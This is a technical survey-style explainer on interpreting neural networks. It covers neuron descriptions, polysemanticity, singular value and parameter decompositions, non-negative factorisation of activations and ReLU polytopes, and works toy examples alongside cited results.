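A neuron may score low because it has no simple meaning or because GPT-4 missed that meaning. Poor descriptions explain some of the low scores, since people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and average scores rose with the capability of the model writing them. Scores can also be too high. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it could still produce a high correlation.

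*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made the descriptions much cheaper to produce. The team, at the research organisation Transluce, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to write them and released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. Low scores are therefore less likely to be due to a weak describer, but the neurons aren't necessarily simple, since the expert may also struggle to describe them.

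Both projects described what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. A description of the neuron's inputs can't distinguish these roles, though its outgoing vector could help. When *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested such descriptions as causal claims, they mostly failed. The paper ends by questioning whether neurons are the best level of analysis.

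### Polysemantic neurons

The main objection to using neurons as units is that many of them respond to unrelated things. Researchers usually discover this by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and noticing that they fall into separate groups. Black and colleagues describe two such neurons. Neuron 233 in InceptionV1's layer inception5a responds to dog noses and metal poles, and a neuron in GPT-2 Medium responds to list commas, prepositions and diminutive adjectives.

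Neuron 233 in InceptionV1 responds to both noses and poles, so including it in an explanation of how the network labels a photograph leaves unclear which of the two the network has detected. Switching the neuron off to change how the network treats dogs might also change how it treats poles. It can be hard to tell whether such a neuron really represents two concepts, because groups that look unrelated to people may share a property that the network uses. Barez and colleagues therefore count a neuron as polysemantic only if it responds to both concepts and changing its activation affects behaviour connected with both. A list of inputs that strongly activate the neuron isn't enough to establish this effect on behaviour.

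Even so, polysemanticity is widespread. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in image or text models, toy models aside, has found evidence of polysemantic ones. The severity of the problem seems to vary with depth, so conclusions about neurons in one layer may not hold for another. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), experiments by Gurnee and co-workers suggest that early layers hold many features in superposition, while middle layers include neurons dedicated to single high-level features.

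One remedy is to give each neuron several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts with broad guesses based on passages that strongly activate the neuron, splits the guesses into simple components and groups these by meaning. It then revises each description against the neuron's measured activations. This could replace a vague label with an accurate list, but the neuron would still add the same output vector to the residual stream whichever item on the list activated it.

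### Reading neurons together

A stronger reply is that a neuron need not have only one meaning. Black and colleagues imagine a neuron A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Only car wheels activate both. Suppose a later neuron adds their activations and has a bias of −1.5. If A and B are both at 1, it outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1.5) = 0.5. If only one of them is at 1, it outputs 0, so the two polysemantic neurons together pick out a single feature. This depends on sparsity, because a photograph of a cat next to a dog would also activate A and B, and therefore the later neuron.

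This kind of overlap isn't always available. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a possible model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. If no other neuron carries the same feature, the later layers and the researcher need some other sign of whether the text is code or a novel.

When features 1 and 2 occur together at full strength in the small network, neurons 1 and 2 each output only 1/2. Neuron 1 also outputs 1/2 when feature 1 occurs alone at half strength, so its activation alone can't distinguish the two cases. Reading the neurons together does distinguish them, because the layer outputs (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the first case and (1/2, 0, 0) in the second.

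But using groups of neurons brings back some of the work that using single neurons seemed to avoid, because researchers need a method for deciding which neurons belong together. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains more than 8 million pairs. Arora and colleagues choose neurons by their estimated effect on a particular behaviour, and on subject–verb agreement the resulting groups are about as small as those built from sparse features. A group chosen this way depends on the behaviour and on the method used to score each neuron's effect, whereas the neurons themselves are the same for every analyst.

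## Directions taken from the weights: singular vectors and parameter components

Factoring a weight matrix is one way to decide which neurons belong together, and it requires no text. The weights hold everything the network learned in training, and results based on them alone can't reflect quirks of a chosen dataset. However, this method doesn't show what the network does on a particular sentence, because it is like reading a program's source code without running it.

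### Singular value decomposition

SVD writes any matrix W as a sum of simple steps:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

The vᵢ are arrows of length 1 in the input space, all at right angles to one another, and the uᵢ are arrows of the same kind in the output space. The singular values sᵢ are positive numbers, listed from largest to smallest. Multiplying an input x by W gives

Wx = s₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + s₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

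Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by sᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. (Here vᵢ is an input direction, whereas in the earlier formula for an MLP it stood for a neuron's outgoing weights.) Each term is a rank-one matrix, so all its outputs lie on one line. The number of terms can't exceed the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. The sum of the first k terms is the closest approximation to W that any k rank-one matrices can give, measured by the squared error in its entries.

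In a transformer, the MLP's first matrix reads from the residual stream and its second matrix writes to it, so the first matrix's vᵢ and the second matrix's uᵢ are directions in the stream. An attention head has no nonlinearity between its value and output matrices. Their product, the OV matrix, determines what the head copies from one token to another, and a second product, the QK matrix, determines which tokens it copies from.

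### Reading singular vectors as words

Geva and colleagues interpreted the outgoing vectors of single neurons by converting them into token scores. In 2022, two researchers did the same with the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium. In one late attention head, the top tokens for one vector related to writing, while those for others related to recordings, newspapers or social media. Reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves their term unchanged, so the opposite direction of each vector can also be interpreted. In another head, opposite directions of one vector corresponded to fire and ice. The same procedure produced no themes on random matrices.

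The researchers counted a direction as readable if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme. They labelled 960 directions by hand and then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. The share that GPT-3 labelled readable often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. The hand-labelled share fell as the singular values shrank, while GPT-3's share stayed level. The first singular vector, which ought to be the most important, was usually among the least informative because its top tokens were all either very common or very rare. The method also had little success with QK matrices.

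Readable word lists are weaker evidence than they look, because SVD also gives readable dimensions when applied to a table that only records how often each word occurs in each document. Stronger evidence comes from deleting a term, replacing W with W − sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and measuring what changes. After a prompt that called for "fire", deleting the "fire" term from a head lowered that word's probability more than deleting other terms did. But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other heads and layers did similar work.

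### Two equal singular values

The three-feature network shows what can go wrong. Its weight matrix W has the rows f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the read directions of its SVD are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the directions that WᵀW stretches without turning. The entries of WᵀW are

- top left: 1² + (−1/2)² + (−1/2)² = 1.5
- bottom right: 0² + 0.87² + (−0.87)² = 1.5
- off the diagonal: 1 × 0 + (−1/2) × 0.87 + (−1/2) × (−0.87) = 0.

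So WᵀW is 1.5 times the identity matrix, and W stretches every direction equally. Both singular values are √1.5 ≈ 1.22, and any two perpendicular vectors of length 1 can serve as v₁ and v₂.

The choice of read directions affects the explanation. Software might return v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), with write directions (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and (0, 0.71, −0.71). These look like "feature 1 against the other two" and "feature 2 against feature 3". Turning both read directions by 30 degrees changes the write directions to (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41), which look like "feature 1 against feature 3" and "feature 2 against the other two". Both decompositions reproduce W exactly, and neither has a separate unit for each feature.

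Exact ties are unusual, but near ties cause almost the same problem. If the weights of neuron 1 were 1% larger, SVD would have a unique answer, with v₁ pointing along f₁. If the weights of neuron 2 were 1% larger instead, v₁ would point along f₂. A tiny change in the weights can therefore rotate the top singular direction by 60 degrees, counting opposite directions as the same. In GPT-2 medium's attention heads, the singular values decay roughly exponentially, so near ties are probably less of a problem there.

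Breaking the tie doesn't recover the features either. Once v₁ lies along f₁, v₂ has to be perpendicular to f₁, so it can't lie along f₂ or f₃, which are both 120 degrees from f₁. A matrix with a two-dimensional input also has at most two singular directions, too few for three features.

### Large and small singular values

Ordering the terms by singular value is another weak point. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix stretches a direction, regardless of how often real activations lie along it. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) uses the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory to investigate which singular values carry what a model has learned. Before training, the weights are random, and the law gives the range in which the singular values of a large random matrix fall. For an m × n matrix with m no larger than n, and independent entries with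 standard deviation σ, the range runs from σ(√n − √m) to σ(√n + √m). After training, singular values outside this range are a sign of learning.

For a square matrix, the lower edge is zero, so no singular value can fall below it. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, the size of the MLP matrices in a small transformer, the edges are about 27.7σ and 83.1σ. Training can therefore push a singular value of such a matrix below the lower edge as well as above the upper one.

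Staats and colleagues found both effects in the language models Bert, Pythia and Llama. One MLP matrix in Bert had outlying singular values at both ends of the range, and the corresponding singular vectors aligned unusually well with the principal components of the layer's activations. The attention output matrices stayed close to their random starting point, with most of their singular values inside the range.

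To see whether the outliers matter, they sorted each matrix's singular values into tenths by size, deleted one tenth at a time from every matrix of a given type in Pythia, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Deleting the largest tenth always made predictions much worse. In the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth hurt predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle. In Bert, deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning the model to answer yes/no questions hardly changed its accuracy, but deleting it after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply.

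Analysts who read only the first few dozen singular vectors of an MLP matrix would miss these directions. That would be a particular problem for anyone studying what fine-tuning changed.

### Singular directions inside heads and MLPs

Instead of ranking directions by size, a researcher can ask which of them a task needs. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, did this for GPT-2 small. They took the SVD of every attention and MLP matrix, with the biases folded in, and gave each singular direction an adjustable mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

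KL(full model, masked model) + λ × (sum of the masks).

KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the full model's, and λ sets the penalty for keeping a direction. In all but the QK matrices, a direction with a mask of 0 carries the signal from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. Keeping the direction therefore helps only if it carries information specific to the original prompt.

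| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of an action | 91.3% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Complete a range with a later year | 95.2% | not reported | 0.33 |

Performance on the pronoun task holds up well after pruning, but an exact match of 0.33 on the third task is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the impact as minimal. The chosen directions came closer to the full model than the method's baselines, which kept the largest directions or random ones. This result is consistent with the finding that a direction's size is a poor guide to its importance.

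Ahmad and colleagues examined more closely one attention head that earlier work had shown helps copy the right name in the first task. Its 7th singular direction separated names from actions, with average readings of 3.5 for words such as "Mary" and −4.4 for words such as "gave". The 28th direction responded to names, often more strongly at a name's first mention. The 1st responded almost entirely to the first token of the text. Describing the head only as a "name mover" would leave out these differences.

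The masks have to be trained on prompts for a particular task, so this step loses the main advantage of working from weights, which is not depending on data. The masks also can only strengthen or weaken fixed singular directions. If the computation uses a direction that lies between two of them, the mask has to keep both. The paper acknowledges this and adds that singular directions are not guaranteed to be meaningful steps in the computation.

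*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a method that needs no training. It splits the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into pairs of singular vectors, one to detect an input pattern and one to write an effect, and estimates how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. The method is reportedly orders of magnitude faster than trained dictionaries and more faithful to the original weights. But every SVD reconstructs its matrix exactly, including in both versions of the three-feature network above, so this kind of fidelity can't show that the pairs are the right units.

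All of these methods factor one matrix at a time and leave out the nonlinearity between the two matrices of an MLP. One kind of layer avoids this problem. A bilinear layer has no ReLU and multiplies pairs of weighted sums, so each hidden neuron computes (w · x)(v · x). Any weighted combination of its outputs can then be written as xᵀBx with a symmetric matrix B, and the eigenvectors eₖ of B split it exactly:

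xᵀBx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

A neuron that multiplies the two coordinates of its input computes x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². This formula describes the whole computation, including the nonlinearity, and can be derived from the weights alone. But the method applies only to models built with layers whose neurons multiply in this way, and the eigenvectors still have to be perpendicular.

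### Learning components instead of computing them

Like SVD, parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of simple parts, but the parts don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. Because this allows far too many possible decompositions, the method selects parts of which only a few are necessary on any given input.

In the three-feature network, W is also the sum of three rank-one matrices, e₁f₁ᵀ + e₂f₂ᵀ + e₃f₃ᵀ, where eᵢ is now the output axis of neuron i. When feature 1 is present, the second component contributes −1/2 to neuron 2, which ReLU turns into 0, so halving or removing that component doesn't change the output. The same is true of the third component, so each input needs only one. In the first SVD above, when feature 2 is present, the two terms contribute (−1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (0, 3/4, −3/4) before ReLU. The correct output is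 (0, 1, 0), but the first term alone gives (0, 1/4, 1/4) and the second alone gives (0, 3/4, 0). Feature 2 therefore needs both terms, as does feature 3, while feature 1 needs only one. The SVD has fewer parts in total but needs an average of 1.67 per input instead of 1.

In this example, the components coincide with the weights of single neurons, but they don't have to, because a component can read and write along any directions.

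*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description, per data point, of the network's behaviour over the training data. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey list the method's practical faults in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to guess in advance how many components are active on each input, and a wrong guess spoils the result. The method also estimates each component's importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

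Their replacement builds each weight matrix from rank-one subcomponents and measures importance by ablation. For every subcomponent, a small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The training procedure then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.

A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on, and the network's output must stay the same wherever it is set. Training also penalises high values of g, so a subcomponent gets a high value only if the output would change without it.

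Randomising the masks makes the test stricter than switching off everything unimportant at once. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same neuron. Removing both leaves the neuron's total unchanged, so we would class both as unimportant if we only removed them together. Random masks can remove one without the other, which changes the total by 5 and shows that both are in use.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including a version of the superposition model from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It recovered the mechanisms in all of them, including two that the earlier method could hardly handle. But each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers is split into several subcomponents, and someone has to group them afterwards.

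### A whole language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach from toy networks to an entire language model. Their version, called VPD, adds a search for the most damaging masks, because random masks can miss a rare combination that breaks the model. The two versions have these training objectives:

| Loss term | What it penalises | 2025 version | VPD (2026) |
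|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Yes | Yes |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in output under random masks | Yes | Yes |
| Layerwise reconstruction | The same, masking one layer at a time | Yes | No |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in output under deliberately damaging masks | No | Yes |
| Importance minimality | High values of g, summed as \|g\|ᵖ | Yes | Yes |
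| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | No | Yes |

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use. Each token needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2%.

Those 205 don't reproduce the model very closely. The original model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token, where lower is better) is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with every subcomponent fully on, 2.84 under random masks, and 3.02 with only the subcomponents whose importance exceeds 0.5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* converts each of the last three losses into the share of training compute at which the original model had performed equally well, which gives 82%, 27% and 8%. The paper's only published comparison is a sparse autoencoder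 that replaced one layer of GPT-4 and scored 10%. VPD replaced every layer, but in a vastly smaller model, so the comparison is rough.

The decomposition only partly meets the requirement that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It was 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions no longer resembled the original model's. The paper argues that complete robustness to such a search might not be desirable, but it is unclear how much robustness a correct decomposition should have.

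VPD's results are more encouraging on feature splitting, another long-standing problem. When researchers enlarge a learned dictionary of activations, broad units tend to break up into narrower ones, so the units depend on the size of the dictionary. VPD's random masks discourage this. If VPD replaced one real mechanism with many specialised copies, each needed on a few inputs, the masks would keep turning on unneeded copies, which would spoil the output. Across four runs with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same. The number in use grew for the comparison dictionaries, called transcoders, which are sparse and trained to imitate an MLP.

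VPD also lost less performance than transcoders for a given number of active units when each method used its usual training objective. That comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When both methods trained on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it did better when the test objective differed from the training one. In intruder detection, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

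The method can find units of attention that span several heads. In the second attention layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix responds to forms of "to be", and one in the key matrix responds to words that tend to come before them, such as "there" and "it". Most query and key subcomponents in this layer have weights in every head, so analyzing one head at a time would split them up.

The approach assumes that a network uses few of its mechanisms at a time. One commenter in an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted this, saying that transformers don't seem very sparse. Two mechanisms that are both used on nearly every token are hard to separate, because inputs rarely use one without the other. Someone replying in the same discussion expected the problem to become much more manageable for mechanisms that are sometimes idle, but was unsure whether the current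 method could separate two that are both active on many tokens.

### Training models with fewer weights

Developers can also train a model so that its weights are easier to divide into units. A weight-sparse model is trained to have mostly zero weights, so each neuron has only a few connections and a single weight becomes a plausible unit. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested this with two sparse and two ordinary models. A language model wrote a short account of when a given weight matters, and the researchers checked the account on text not used to write it. They wanted accounts that hold across the whole training distribution, because a weight can have one function on the examples chosen for a study and another elsewhere.

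Between 17% and 35% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, compared with 5% to 9% in the ordinary ones. Sparsity helps considerably, but at least 65% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack an adequate short account. Only models trained to be sparse benefit, so this doesn't help a researcher who has to explain an ordinary model already in use.

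## Directions taken from activations: non-negative factorisation

Factoring recorded activations, instead of weights, can show which directions a network uses on real text.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD applied to activations. The researcher records a layer's vectors for many tokens, subtracts their average from each, and makes them the columns of a matrix. In the SVD of this matrix, the uᵢ are directions in activation space, and the singular values measure how widely the activations spread along each. Researchers have long used PCA to study neural networks. Barez and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which Elman used it to follow the hidden state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word.

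PCA finds features only if they vary more than anything else in the activations, and in language models they often don't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the first principal component alone held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is massive activations, a few enormous values that early MLPs write into a few coordinates at certain tokens. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

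PCA also has the same tie between directions as the SVD of the small network's weights, because the three stream vectors vary equally in every direction. It can therefore return any perpendicular pair. The same happens with the hidden neurons, whose activations are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting their average leaves three vectors that lie in a plane and vary equally in every direction within it. PCA therefore finds two arbitrary directions, even though each neuron already matches one feature.

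### Parts that only add

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) drops the demand for right angles and restricts the signs instead. If A holds the activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, NMF looks for

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Z or Y.

Each column of Z is a part, and Y lists how strongly each part is present at each token. The researcher chooses the number of parts, k, in advance.

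NMF rebuilds a vector only by adding parts together. Whatever a part contains therefore appears in every vector that uses it, so the parts tend to be easy to interpret. When applied to images, for example, NMF often finds parts such as eyes and noses. PCA can add a large amount of one direction and then cancel most of it with another, so a single PCA direction may not resemble anything in the data.

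NMF suits image classifiers with ReLU because their activations are never negative. In 2018, Olah and colleagues used it to gather an image model's many neurons into a few groups that a person could take in at once. CRAFT, a method from 2023, used it to extract visual concepts, and Black and colleagues used NMF directions in their work on polytopes. Barez and colleagues note that the NMF decomposition is unique if every part occurs in nearly pure form in at least one example. PCA lacks such a guarantee when variances tie.

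### Semi-NMF on a language model

Activations in language models are rarely all non-negative. The residual stream has both positive and negative entries, and so do hidden neurons in models that replace ReLU with a smoother function. Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan described in 2010, lets A and Z have entries of either sign and requires only Y to be non-negative. The factorisation still only adds parts, but two parts can now partly cancel, because one may be positive on a neuron where the other is negative.

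In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to the hidden neurons of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For their main tests, they had GPT-4o-mini write 200 sentences, ten on each of 20 concepts. They ran these through the model and recorded the hidden activations at every token as the columns of A. They then filled Z with random numbers and Y with random non-negative numbers, and alternated between two updates.

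With Y fixed, finding the best Z is an ordinary least-squares problem, and it has a closed-form answer:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where the small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. With Z fixed, the same approach could make entries of Y negative, so the second update multiplies each entry by a correction factor:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) ).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division is also entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. Everything under the root is non-negative, so no strength can change sign. The factor is above 1 where using more of a part would reduce the error and below 1 where using less would. It equals 1 when ZᵀA = ZᵀZY, where small changes in Y no longer reduce the error.

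At each step they also keep only the largest p% of the entries in each column of Z, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. With p = 1, a part in Llama-3.1-8B uses about 140 of the layer's 14,336 hidden neurons. This setting scored highest for steering concepts in all five layers tested. For detecting concepts, 10% did better in four of six layers, though the differences were small compared with the variation between features. The results therefore don't support Shafran and colleagues' claim that 1% is the best setting for detection as well as steering.

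Finally, they multiply each part z by the MLP's output weights to get its effect on the stream:

f = W₂z = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …,

where vⱼ is the outgoing vector of neuron j. Each feature is thus a small weighted group of neurons with a known effect on the stream, and its row of Y shows which tokens produced it. One row for Llama was highest on forms of the word "resonate", and another on phrases about ancient texts and stone carvings.

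Y covers only the tokens in A, so to apply a part to new text, Shafran and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the part and the new activation vector. The parts detected concepts about as well by this measure as the latents of much larger sparse autoencoders. But the factorisation can only find patterns that occur in the sentences it is given. GPT-4o-mini was told to write sentences that strongly exhibit the chosen concept, so ordinary text would be a harder test.

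### Seven days, one shared group

The parts also show how one neuron can contribute to several features. Shafran and colleagues took the parts that responded to days of the week and counted how many of the strongest neurons each pair shared. All seven days shared a core group of neurons that overlapped little with unrelated parts. Saturday and Sunday shared further neurons, as did the five working days.

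They then tested the groups in GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the prompt "I think that", amplified one group of neurons at a time, and measured the change in the logit of each day's name. (A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. If one token's logit rises by 1 relative to another's, its odds against that token grow 2.7-fold.)

| Day | Rise from the shared neurons | Rise from the day's own neurons | Effect of the day's own neurons on the other six days |
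|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | 5.7 | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | 5.4 | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | 5.8 | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Friday | 6.0 | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | 5.4 | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Sunday | 4.7 | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The shared neurons raise all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's own neurons raise that day, and they lower the other days in 40 of 42 cases. In the two exceptions, Thursday's neurons slightly raise Wednesday and Saturday's slightly raise Sunday, both neighbouring days. Tuesday's neurons hardly raise Tuesday and mainly suppress the other days, which a list of the tokens they promote would not show.

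Each core neuron marks a weekday as part of the group, but on its own it might seem polysemantic because it takes part in seven features. The figures cover only the names of days, so they don't show whether the core neurons also raise related words such as "month", or how much effect amplifying a random group of the same size would have.

### Factoring the parts again

Shafran and colleagues found the broader groups by applying semi-NMF to its own output. After the first factorisation, A ≈ Z₀Y₀, they factor the parts themselves using a smaller k, so that Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁ and

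A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y₀.

The columns of Z₁ are broader parts, and Y₁ gives the weight of each broad part in each narrower one. Since Y₁ and Y₀ are non-negative, their product is too, and it gives each broad part's strength at each original token. The researchers repeated this with 400, 200, 100 and 50 parts, then adjusted all the factors together to reduce the total error. When they applied the method to GPT-2 Small with sentences about units of time, the parts for single days merged into parts for the middle and end of the week, and then into one part for days in general.

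A factorisation with fewer parts has to merge something, so Shafran and colleagues tested whether the merged parts have a meaningful effect on the model. They factored activations from 873 sentences into 500 parts and then into 200, and linked each broad parent to its narrower children. They then steered the model with each part separately and recorded which tokens it promoted most. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46% of the children's most promoted tokens were also among the parent's top 50, against 5% for randomly chosen parts. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 37% and 0%. Children of the same parent shared almost no top tokens, so they don't simply duplicate one another.

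The random comparison is too easy to establish that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP and not an artefact of semi-NMF, although the paper takes the result as strong evidence of this. The second factorisation fits parents to reconstruct their children, which alone would lead us to expect some overlap in the tokens they promote. In addition, more than half of the children's top tokens were missing from the parent's list.

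### How far it scales

The main benchmarks used between 100 and 400 parts, while sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of latents. Shafran and colleagues list using fewer than 500 parts as a weakness. Adding parts usually improved concept detection, but it made detection worse in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because there were then more parts than meaningful patterns in that layer.

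*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) applied a much larger semi-NMF to the vision model DINOv2, factoring a layer into eight times as many parts as it has units. AI judges ranked these parts first for coherence among twelve sets of units, but the parts explained only 57% of the variance in the activations. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction from these parts lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%. PCA, by contrast, explained 84% of the variance and kept accuracy at 81.8% with only a quarter as many directions as the layer has units, but its directions scored lower than the original units on a separate measure of coherence.

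In language models, later work has kept the factorisations small or changed the method. To erase a concept such as Harry Potter from a model, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) runs a separate semi-NMF for each concept and layer and removes the matching directions from the MLP weights. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 44% of multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Editing the token embeddings (the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer) lowered this to 29%, so part of the knowledge was outside the activations that semi-NMF had factored.

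Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, reached 32,000 units in the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with a different method. Their model divides the stream into regions, each with a centre and ten directions along which activations vary around that centre. Rotating the ten directions within a region does not change the fit, so the unit is the region with its whole subspace.

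### Factoring the stream or the neurons

The three-feature network shows how much depends on which activations a researcher factors. Semi-NMF of the stream with three parts has infinitely many exact answers, because any three directions that surround the origin can be added in non-negative amounts to reach every point in the plane. Two of the answers are easy to compare:

| Feature present | Strengths of the parts f₁, f₂, f₃ | Strengths of the parts −f₁, −f₂, −f₃ |
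|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| f₂ | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| f₃ | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

The right-hand column works because the three directions sum to zero, so f₁ = −f₂ − f₃. A person reading those parts would describe the first as "feature 2 or feature 3". Both columns fit perfectly, and the only reason to choose the left-hand one is a preference for few active parts.

The update rule for Y has no such bias. Suppose the parts are already f₁, f₂ and f₃, the stream holds f₂, and every strength starts at 1. The first update gives (0.82, 1.41, 0.82), and further updates settle near (0.72, 1.72, 0.72). These final strengths reconstruct f₂ exactly, since adding the same amount of all three parts changes nothing, but they make all three parts look active. Keeping only the largest entries of Z would not help. In the stream, it would force every part onto a coordinate axis, and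 three such parts can't rebuild the three vectors.

NMF of the hidden neurons' activations with three parts has only one solution, up to the order and scale of the parts. The vector for feature 1 is (1, 0, 0). NMF allows no negative values, so parts can't cancel each other, and this vector must come from a part that involves only neuron 1. The same reasoning applies to the other two vectors, so the three vectors account for all three parts.

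Semi-NMF does not have this guarantee, even on the hidden neurons. The parts (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) also fit exactly, with feature 2 as the sum of the first two. Restricting each part to a single neuron rules this out, and the restriction makes sense here because the features lie on the neurons' axes. Even with NMF, whether the answer is unique depends on the data. If features 1 and 2 only ever occurred together, the layer would output (1/2, 1/2, 0) each time, and NMF could treat the pair as one part.

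Hidden activations are easier to factor than the stream because ReLU has already removed the negative interference that the stream still contains. But they include only the information this MLP reads from the stream. Without neuron 3, the other two neurons would both output 0 whenever feature 3 was present, so no factorisation of their activations could find feature 3, even though the stream still stores it.

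## Polytopes: regions in which the network is linear

The parts that a factorisation finds are the same for every input, but a ReLU layer treats inputs differently depending on which neurons they turn on. Black and colleagues argue that describing a network by directions alone misses this, and propose using polytopes, the regions in which the same neurons stay on, as units instead.

### How neurons cut up activation space

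A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b is on where w · x + b is positive and off otherwise. The boundary, where w · x + b = 0, is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The weights set its orientation, and the bias shifts it towards or away from the origin. Each neuron in a layer has one such boundary, and together the boundaries divide the layer's input space into convex polytopes, some of which extend to infinity.

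Inside a polytope, the layer computes

D(Wx + b) = (DW)x + Db,

where b now lists all the biases and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Crossing a boundary changes one entry of D, and with it the map.

Later layers add more cuts. A second-layer neuron takes the first layer's output as input, and that output is given by a different affine map in each polytope, so the neuron's boundary bends wherever it meets a first-layer boundary. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give an example with two inputs. Three first-layer neurons cut the plane into seven regions, and the boundary of one second-layer neuron forms a ring that splits six of them in two. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) calls the resulting function an affine spline,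 a continuous function made of affine pieces.

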